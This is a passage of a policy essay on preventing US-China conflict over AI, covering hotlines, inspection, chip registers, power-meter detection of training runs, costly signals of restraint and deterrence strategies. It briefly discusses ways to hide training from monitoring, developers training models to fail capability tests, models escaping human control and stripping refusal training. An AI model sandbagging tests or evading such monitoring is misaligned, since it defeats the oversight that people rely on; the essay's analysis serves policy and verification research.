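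A broad disclosure agreement would probably help less than a hotline in the first hours of a crisis. Its main value would be the record it builds over time. If governments routinely reported small escapes, an official in Beijing who heard about a large one would know that such accidents happen and what they usually look like. In the example above, that official might start with a 20 percent suspicion of a deliberate attack instead of 50 percent, and a bare denial would then reduce it to about 14 percent.

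Burnham's proposal faces resistance from Washington, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. An agreement without the United States would exclude the country with most of the leading laboratories. Britain might do better to start with something smaller, such as a list of officials in each capital whom others can call about an AI incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hotlines for the Digital Age* (2023) describes UN negotiations on a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. The UN opened a directory of contacts in 2024, without requiring members to agree on who had attacked whom.

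## Verification: what inspection has achieved and what it could check in AI

Verification means checking a rival's claims, such as its answers to questions about an AI program, and especially checking whether it is keeping an agreement. Governments can do this from a distance with their own satellites and sensors (national technical means), or they can send inspectors.

Verification lowers the pressure to attack partly by replacing guesses with facts. In the earlier example, an alarm about a rival's program was right 17 percent of the time. Suppose inspectors then visit, and they correctly flag 90 percent of the programs that are near a dangerous threshold and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. The chance that the program is near the threshold falls to about 2 percent if the inspectors give it a clean report and rises to about 79 percent if they flag it. About 18 of the 23 programs that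 set off the alarm would get a clean report.

Inspection also gives warning of cheating, so a government can wait rather than attack early. Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching a secret project each month. A project that takes a year has about a 1 percent chance of finishing undetected, but one that takes three months has a 34 percent chance. American negotiators reasoned this way about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They wanted Iran to need about a year, instead of two or three months, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Nobody knows how long a state that broke an AI agreement would need to develop a dangerous capability.

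### Why states refuse inspection

Although inspection can be useful, states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who learns enough to be reassured may also learn enough to help an attacker. For example, an inspector checking that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how well it is defended.

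In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and the other wants to stop it. Suppose that each period of secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught and punished, and keeping the agreement is worth *S* more than losing it. Inspectors catch unfinished work with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount for the future, the state does better to keep the agreement if

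[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the agreement ends if the work succeeds or inspectors catch it first. The right side is the expected gain. If *λ* and *k* are both 0.1, *S* is 2 and *G* is 6, inspectors need to catch about 17 percent of unfinished work, or 50 percent if *G* is 12.

If any inspection thorough enough to catch more than 40 percent of cheating would reveal so much that the other side would be tempted to attack, an agreement is possible when *G* is 6 but not when it is 12. Without that limit on inspection, Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could look harder.

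The limit on inspection depends on what inspectors have to look at and which other secrets are nearby. Inspectors can check a few large, slow factories without learning much else, but searching every military base for something small would reveal far more about other secrets.

### What past inspectors counted and missed

The record of arms control fits this argument fairly well:

| | What they counted | Who looked | What they missed |
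|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I, 1972** | Launchers for long-range missiles | Each side's own satellites | The number of warheads on each missile |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Nothing | Nobody | A huge Soviet weapons program |
| **Stockholm, 1986** | Troops and tanks in large exercises | Officers from other member states | Smaller exercises and most naval activity |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Inspectors from the other side | Some Soviet missiles already given to allies |
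| **Iraq after 1991** | Banned weapons, materials and factories | UN and IAEA inspectors | Much of the biological program, until 1995 |
| **Iran, 2015** | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | IAEA inspectors and cameras | Possible work at military bases |

In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union broadly froze their numbers of missile launchers. They allowed no inspectors, but each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Similar talks in 1964 had failed, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone, and both sides soon added warheads while their launcher numbers stayed about the same.

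The Stockholm agreement dealt directly with the fear of surprise attack. Less than three years after Able Archer, 35 states promised to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops. They also accepted inspections they could not refuse, with inspectors arriving within 36 hours of a request. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Because the agreement did not limit anyone's forces, the officers only had to confirm that the exercise was not preparation for an attack, and they could do that without entering a weapons factory.

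The INF negotiators had a harder problem, because the missiles they wanted to ban were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed permanent inspectors at only one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, American inspectors used a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed five years later.

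In Iraq, the trade-off was severe. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also protected him from assassins, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam mostly obstructed inspections of these sites, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. American investigators later concluded that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, but Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, think he was protecting his own life. If they are right, Iraq had given up its weapons but could not prove it without endangering Saddam.

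The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Critics complained that inspectors had no routine access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman answer that easy access might have given the United States targets for a future war, so Iran would probably have refused it. The 2025 strikes make that worry look reasonable. Iran accused the IAEA of helping the attackers and suspended cooperation, though no public evidence shows that inspection data was used to choose targets.

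The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials attributed the deaths to contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would fail to catch violators and would endanger military and commercial secrets. Biology is a discouraging precedent for AI because in both fields the same equipment serves peaceful and military work.

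### Whether AI can be inspected at all

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that cooperation over a technology with civilian and military uses depends on how easily an observer can tell those uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its uses are hard to tell apart and it has spread widely. They reject the popular idea of an IAEA for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors trying to understand a leading AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it.

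Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Its members could require watermarks, special hardware or isolated networks for military systems. They point to rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets were still above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

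A cartel might help with weapons that governments openly declare. It would help less with the warning signs that could provoke an attack on an AI program, because a commercial model that finds software flaws for engineers can also find them for spies. Anyone trying to cheat could also leave the watermark off.

Some promises about military AI would be hard to check under any system. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how November's pledge will work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons but consider verification workable for some other AI agreements.

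Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because they expect that building it would require the very largest data centers. A state could also keep its training clusters separate from its military computers, so that inspectors would see fewer military secrets. They think even quite imperfect checks would be enough, because both sides would have so much to lose from a race.

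In the inequality, a decisive strategic advantage would make *G* very large, which calls for stricter inspection. But if a race could also end in war or loss of control, the value of avoiding it makes *S* large too. With *G* at 12, raising *S* from 2 to 6 cuts the share of unfinished work that inspectors must catch from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right if leaders fear the race itself about as much as they want to win it. A government confident that it can control its own AI will see a smaller *S* and have more reason to cheat.

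### Chip registers

Most proposals start with hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI requires it. A chip register would record where each advanced chip is and who owns it, from the factory onward. It would reveal large purchases and missing chips, but not how anyone used the chips.

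Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could reliably track new chips because only a few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. Existing chips are harder to trace. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Their confidence about new chips also depends on most of the factories being outside China. If China makes more of its own chips, as Beijing now wants, tracking new chips would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

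Owners could evade a register by smuggling chips or failing to declare old ones. A trusted server could help catch smuggling by sending a message to a chip and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add this check through a software update. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would require some form of location check on exported American chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that future chips stop working if their location cannot be verified.

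A register is among the proposals closest to being ready, and it would reveal nothing about the models. But a complete register would be close to a list of targets. Governments could reduce this danger by giving it to a neutral body, though Iraq's experience gives them reason to worry about spies there. Alternatively, they could exchange regional totals and let inspectors check a few sites chosen at random.

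### Data-center inspection

Governments would also want to find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner works hard to conceal them.

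Inspecting a declared data center is much easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that the two sides jointly watch everything that goes in and out, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. They think governments could be ready to do this in under two years. Cameras inside would show whether anyone added, removed or altered chips. Inspectors would not need to see a model, but they would learn the site's layout and security, which would be useful to a saboteur.

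*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes requiring owners to switch off their chips at sites where monitoring is not good enough. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stay off. A shutdown is simple to verify and reveals few secrets, but it could cost the owner billions of dollars in lost business.

### Checks on what the chips are running

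The biggest problem for both proposals is that the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to tell the two uses apart with an electricity meter outside the owner's control. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, then calculate again, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. Serving customers produces no steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

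In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. They then tested eight ways to hide training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way took 93 to 267 percent more computing power to get an equally good model.

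This approach resembles the INF sensor, because inspectors would learn one thing from a power reading and almost nothing about the model. It is far from ready, since Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data rather than readings from a real data center. The meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. It might also miss newer kinds of training in which models spend most of their time attempting tasks, since that looks more like serving customers. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, inspectors who ran the test every day at 500 data centers would get a false alarm about every two days, so an alarm should lead only to a closer look.

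A closer look would reveal more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical:

- **Security features in the chips.** These would log what the chips do, but each side would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with.
- **Devices that copy the data passing between chips.** Inspectors could compare the copies with what the owner declared.
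- **Sensors that measure power and other physical signals.** These would show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Inspectors would rerun samples of that work on a small, trusted cluster.

The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. All three are ready now, and they suit AI because large projects employ many people. But nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses its staff carefully and threatens employees' families. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

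The hardest part is checking the data without exposing trade secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified, where software would analyze sensitive records and report only whether the owner had complied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence of a cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust, though someone would still have to analyze that evidence. If such methods work, Vaynman and Volpe's objection to inspection is much weaker. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that with enough preparation the problems would be no worse than those negotiators solved for nuclear weapons.

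### Shared capability tests

Governments fear what a model can do, so it would make sense to test its capabilities directly. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector would need to know that the model tested is the one in use and that the results are genuine. Otherwise a developer could submit a weaker version or train the model to fail certain tests. Even genuine results could understate the model's capabilities if the testers did not know how to elicit them fully.

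These tests would also expose the most secrets. An inspector with full access to a model might steal it, and even a test score alone would reveal how good the rival was at, say, breaking into networks. The tests would also reveal which attacks the testers had thought of.

Joint tests of unreleased models therefore seem a long way off, but the two governments could share testing methods now. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that they compare ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control. The official dialogue could cover the sensitive parts, and meetings of independent experts could cover the rest.

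Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) recall a useful precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. Washington had long suspected Moscow of exceeding an agreed limit, and the experiment let both sides try out their instruments before they had to rely on them. A similar experiment for AI could use a publicly available model and an ordinary data center, which would put no secrets at risk. There is some interest on both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for joint work on methods that both countries could trust, but cautions that existing methods vary in maturity.

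### When algorithms improve

Limits on training compute have the same weakness as limits on missile launchers. Better algorithms allow the same number of chips to train a more capable model, just as multiple warheads allowed the same number of launchers to hit more targets. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two thirds each year. In a little over two years, 10,000 chips would be enough, and inspectors could no longer rely on satellites to find the site.

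Some proposed limits are already near or below that point. Four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the chip speed used earlier, 1,000 chips could reach the lowest limit in 29 days. Inspectors could enforce the highest limit more easily, because 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it, but it would permit runs ten times as large as the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

 

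Governments could lower the limit every year, but inspections would then cover more and more ordinary companies. They could also monitor nearly every advanced chip, whatever the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten find that registers and checks at known sites hold up fairly well as the limit falls, because inspectors track each chip, but that finding hidden chips becomes impossible. Governments therefore have good reason to start a register early, while a dangerous project still needs a site too large to hide easily.

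Another option is to restrict research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including methods to find covert projects and monitor declared organizations that pose a high risk. But a new algorithm may fit on a few pages, and inspectors looking for one would have to read a company's most valuable ideas. The trade-off between transparency and security would probably be worse here than for any check on hardware.

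### Whether disclosure calms or alarms a rival

An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both countries would plausibly want these warnings if they expected development to continue and did not think a small lead could become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead could bring a lasting, decisive advantage, the leading country would have more reason to hide its lead.

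A rival that expects to catch up could likewise tolerate the news, but it would confirm the fears of a rival that expects to be permanently dominated. Mueller adds, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that openness about technology can make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack.

The kind of danger a government discloses also matters. If American researchers found that a model had tried to escape their control, they could tell China how to test for the same behavior, and both countries would be safer. If they found that a model could break into Chinese power stations, the announcement alone would frighten China. They could reassure China by listing the flaws the model could exploit, so that Chinese engineers could repair them, but the United States would then lose a weapon. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that states sometimes hide their strength for this reason,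 even when hiding it leads to war.

Governments should therefore agree in advance on what happens after a bad test result, such as a pause in training while both sides repair their systems. Without such a plan, the other side could use an inspector's report of a dangerous capability as its best evidence yet that an attack is justified.

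## Signals of restraint and promises a rival could believe

Inspectors can find out what a rival's AI is able to do, and a hotline can carry a promise about how the rival will use it, but neither gives a government much reason to believe the promise. A state with no wish to dominate others will promise restraint, but so will an ambitious state that needs a few months without interference to finish its program. To be convincing, a peaceful state has to send what political scientists call a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating.

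In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask what signals the United States could send if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They want the United States to convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries. The United States would keep its lead in AI and give up only the option of using that lead to destroy or subjugate other states. They argue that this is in its own interest, because a war with a near equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States could expect to win.

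A promise of restraint from the American government can matter even though private companies build most American AI. The government could buy the companies' most powerful systems, and rivals may not distinguish the companies from the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American state power.

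### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts signals by when the state pays for them and whether the cost depends on what it does afterward. He was interested in how a state proves that it is willing to fight. The same four types can be applied to a promise not to:

| | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
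| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| **Sunk costs** | Now | No | The government builds expensive facilities for testing AI models |
| **Installment costs** | Later | No | It pays year after year to account for how its data centers use their chips |
| **Reducible costs** | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | It houses chips in a foreign country that could seize them |

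The examples of sunk and installment costs come from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University.

A public promise is credible only if someone would punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from breaking it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them might not need their cooperation.

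Sunk costs cannot show a rival that a government is restrained, because an aggressive government has more to gain from sending the same signal. Suppose a preventive attack would leave the United States worse off by 10, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 10 for a signal that prevented the attack. An aggressive government would accept up to 60, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore send any signal the restrained one would, so a rival learns nothing from seeing it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

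Reducible costs are more promising because they give the state a material reason to keep its word, whether or not breaking it would anger anyone. Patell and Guest suggest placing American chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could go on using the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Money would work less well, since the United States could wait until it had been repaid and then attack.

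It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. The United States might take them back by force, although it would have to strike its rival and the host country at the same time. The host would need to be independent enough to defy Washington, and Washington would probably hesitate to trust such a country with its most valuable hardware.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people notice these differences. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country threatening war over territory and judge whether it would carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were very high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that members of Israel's parliament also judged a country more resolved after it sent sunk-cost or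 tied-hands signals.

Both studies tested threats, and their results may not apply to promises of restraint. A state determined to fight usually has more to gain from a believable threat than a bluffer does, so it will give up more to make one. But a state that plans to break a promise of restraint has the most to gain from being believed.

### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect every kind of signal. They call the first the power shift problem. It is an extreme form of the commitment problem, in which the gains from domination may far exceed any loss a state can accept today. Forfeiting a trillion dollars would hurt the United States now, but it might be a minor expense if AI had made the American economy many times larger.

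They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. A government may make a promise sincerely and change its mind later. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who stay in office may want more once they can have it. A Chinese official who completely trusted the current American president would still have to think about the next one.

Patell and Guest's appendix shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. Let *c* be what a preventive conflict would cost its rival, and *V* what the rival would lose if it were dominated. If the rival attacks, it loses *c* for certain. If it waits, it loses *V* with probability *p*. It therefore holds back only if

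*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict, the rival will attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the other government's intentions will change. Few governments would be that sure of another country's politics ten years ahead. The formula applies when the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to restrain an aggressive government. A penalty larger than the gains from domination would make the government's intentions irrelevant, but no realistic penalty is that large.

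The formula also implies that reassurance is better at preventing war than at preventing sabotage. If the rival expects the consequences of covert sabotage to be only a fiftieth as bad for it as domination, it will hold back only if *p* is at most 2 percent. A promise good enough to dissuade China from a missile attack might therefore do little to discourage it from hacking.

So far the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is hard in that case, though perhaps possible with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They think real governments will be less certain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible at all, or that the United States is on track to get one. If it puts the overall chance of an American advantage at *q*, it holds back as long as *p* is no more than *c*/(*qV*):

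| Chance of a decisive American advantage | Highest *p* at which the rival avoids war | Highest *p* at which it avoids sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 10% | 2% |
| **50%** | 20% | 4% |
| **25%** | 40% | 8% |

A rival that expects to catch up is even easier to reassure, because American restraint would have to last only until the rival caught up. This fits the present situation fairly well, since China is probably less than a year behind.

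But a warning sign removes the doubt that makes reassurance feasible. If Chinese intelligence reported that an American laboratory had automated its research, *q* might jump from 25 to 75 percent in a week, and the highest tolerable *p* would fall from 40 percent to about 13. New institutions and treaties take years to set up, so a government that waits until its rivals are alarmed before trying to reassure them will probably be too late.

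### Giving up the ability to dominate

The most complete solution would be for a state to make itself unable to threaten its rivals' survival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It could also build systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when an American general gives the order. Rivals who were confident in this guarantee would not need to worry about who was president.

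Nobody can yet guarantee to a rival that an AI model will refuse to design weapons. Developers cannot reliably make a model refuse a request, and anyone who holds a copy can cheaply undo its refusal training. To trust such a guarantee, a rival would have to know that the model was safe when it was built, that nobody had altered it since, and that no secret model existed elsewhere. Even a model that always refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction.

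To close the last gap, each model would have to refuse to help build any successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest point out that this would itself be dangerous. People need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a method for making good principles permanent would work equally well for bad ones.

Guarantees about weapons may be more practical than guarantees about AI. Patell and Guest revive the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 proposal for "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would need a way to detect an attack, and its owner might fake one to unlock it. A simpler version would disable a missile whenever it entered a particular country's airspace. This would depend only on the missile's location, which is much harder to dispute than whether an attack has occurred. Either version would reassure a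 rival only if such weapons made up a large part of the arsenal and the owner could not secretly build ordinary ones.

Patell and Guest's most drastic proposal is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centers if the United States strikes first. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments willing to enforce it. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and are not sure it should.

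### What Washington could do now

For the near future, Patell and Guest propose weaker measures that might be convincing together. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint to posts overseeing secret weapons programs. The Defense Department could adopt a policy against using AI-derived weapons in a first strike.

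Congress could also require the president to consult it before any first strike. Patell and Guest warn that the law would need careful wording, because a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Covert action needs its own rules, and tighter reporting requirements would be useful because covert attacks are the kind governments are most tempted to try. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees, but can tell only a small group of leaders in extraordinary circumstances, and can sometimes tell nobody in advance and explain why afterward.

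How much this would reassure Beijing depends on whether it expects presidents to follow the rules. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which some members of Congress disputed. A Chinese analyst would reasonably conclude that a president might ignore a duty to consult in a crisis.

Some of these measures could even frighten a rival. If the Pentagon announced special safeguards for weapons invented by AI, foreign intelligence services would suspect that it had such weapons. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* also cautions that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and recommends practicing them in exercises with competitors as well as allies. That seems sensible, because senders are bad at judging how a rival will interpret their signals.

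### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a military option for the sake of stability. In the 1960s, American strategists came to see missile defenses as dangerous because a country that could shoot down a small number of missiles might launch a surprise attack to destroy most of its opponent's forces, hoping to stop the few that remained. Soviet leaders at first found this argument absurd, since a defense kills nobody. By 1972 they had accepted limits, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

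The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and the two governments agreed in 1974 to reduce this to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built its site in North Dakota to defend a field of missiles, then closed it within months of finishing it.

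The ABM Treaty worked somewhat like a foreclosure guarantee, because it limited what each side could do and neither had to trust the other's intentions. A nationwide defense needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could easily see, so the other side would have time to respond to a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union took until 1989 to admit the violation and agree to tear the radar down, but one radar did not give it a working defense.

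The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably made the American and Soviet governments more confident that any missiles surviving a first strike would get through, since neither side was allowed to build a large defense against them. It did much less to ease their other fears of attack. It placed no limits on the accurate American missiles that Soviet leaders feared, and it was in force in 1981 when the KGB began Operation RYAN, an effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. The treaty was also weak evidence of good intentions. Missile defenses in the 1970s were expensive and unreliable, so even a state that hoped to win a nuclear war would have lost little by giving them up.

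Either country could leave the treaty with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States was far stronger than Russia, and American leaders worried more about missiles from smaller states. Both of Patell and Guest's difficulties had appeared, though only after three decades. Russia did not attack, because it could still retaliate with thousands of warheads. But it developed new weapons meant to evade American defenses, and President Vladimir Putin blamed the withdrawal when he presented them in 2018.

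An AI treaty modeled on this one would have to restrict something as large and slow to build as those radars, possibly new data centers. It could not rely on a rule about how a model behaves, because the model's owner could change that behavior overnight.

### Becoming harder to overwhelm

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium," begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. Unlike Patell and Guest's proposal, in which the leading state promises not to abuse its lead, Mazarr's would also bind the state that is behind, which often has more reason to attack.

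He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem, so he adds three other elements. The United States would improve its intelligence about foreign AI, partly to trace attacks and notice when a model escapes control. It would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society more resilient by dispersing and defending data centers, improving cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep running when damaged. A country that expects to survive an attack and retaliate has less reason to panic when its rival makes progress.

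Mazarr's strategy suits the gradual, uneven path to superintelligence that he expects, but it would help less if one country suddenly pulled far ahead. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about foreign AI, and he lists hiding parts of the US AI industry as one way to protect it. These two measures would conflict if China copied the strategy, because each government would find it harder to see what the other was doing.

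Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which relies on a resilient AI industry and defenses against AI-enabled forces, needs even less trust. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster however the race went, instead of trying to win it or slow it down.

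In the formula, promises of restraint reduce *p*, while resilience reduces *V*. If a country's defenses would halve its losses under a dominant rival, it can tolerate twice the chance that the rival will turn aggressive. Resilience on the rival's side also discourages an attack, since an attack on a well-protected program is more likely to fail. A government can build its own defenses without anyone's permission, and they do not disappear when another country elects a new leader.

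The main limitation is that each country can lower only its own *V*. American resilience makes Washington less afraid of China without reassuring Beijing about the United States. For AGI Rideout to reduce pressure on both sides, China would have to adopt something similar, and American leaders would have to accept a China that was harder to coerce. Defenses against AI-enabled forces may also look offensive. For example, a system that protects American networks by disabling Chinese hacking tools would give Beijing another reason to worry.

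RAND has since proposed a broader plan. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, its "Freedom of Action" strategy would have the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go. The plan includes technology for verifying agreements, which could help reassure rivals, but it also aims to secure an American geopolitical advantage. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to maximize the long-term options of American decision-makers. A state that keeps every option open cannot make a believable promise, because that requires giving up at least the option that frightens rivals most.

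### When threats and reassurance conflict

Deterrence by threat also depends on a promise, although it seems to be the opposite of all these proposals. Schelling argued that "stop or I will attack" has no force unless the target believes it will be safe if it stops. The same is true of MAIM. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, those rivals must also leave ordinary AI development alone, or nobody would gain by holding back.

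A threat and a reassurance can support each other when the target knows which conduct is forbidden and the other side can see whether the target has complied. The ABM Treaty met both conditions, but AI mostly does not meet them yet because ordinary and dangerous programs use the same data centers.

The two also conflict over how a government should treat its own facilities:

| | What should prevent an attack or a bid for dominance | What a government should do with its data centers |
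|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | Rivals believe that the leader will not threaten their survival | Let others check what they are used for |
| **Resilient Equilibrium** | Both sides promise not to attack, and both could survive an attack | Disperse, defend and partly hide them |
| **AGI Rideout** | An attack would achieve little, and so would a lead in AI | Make them harder to disrupt |
| **MAIM** | Anyone who tries to dominate expects sabotage | Leave them exposed to sabotage |

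If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing believed in MAIM, the same concrete walls would reassure one government and alarm the other.

Preparing for sabotage can also make a promise of restraint hard to believe. To sabotage a Chinese program at short notice, American agencies would probably need access to its networks in advance. If Chinese engineers found the intruders, Beijing would not believe a formal pledge not to attack Chinese AI, and it would have reason to doubt other American pledges too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger of sabotage to push wary governments toward inspections, but a government that had sincerely renounced sabotage could no longer apply that pressure.

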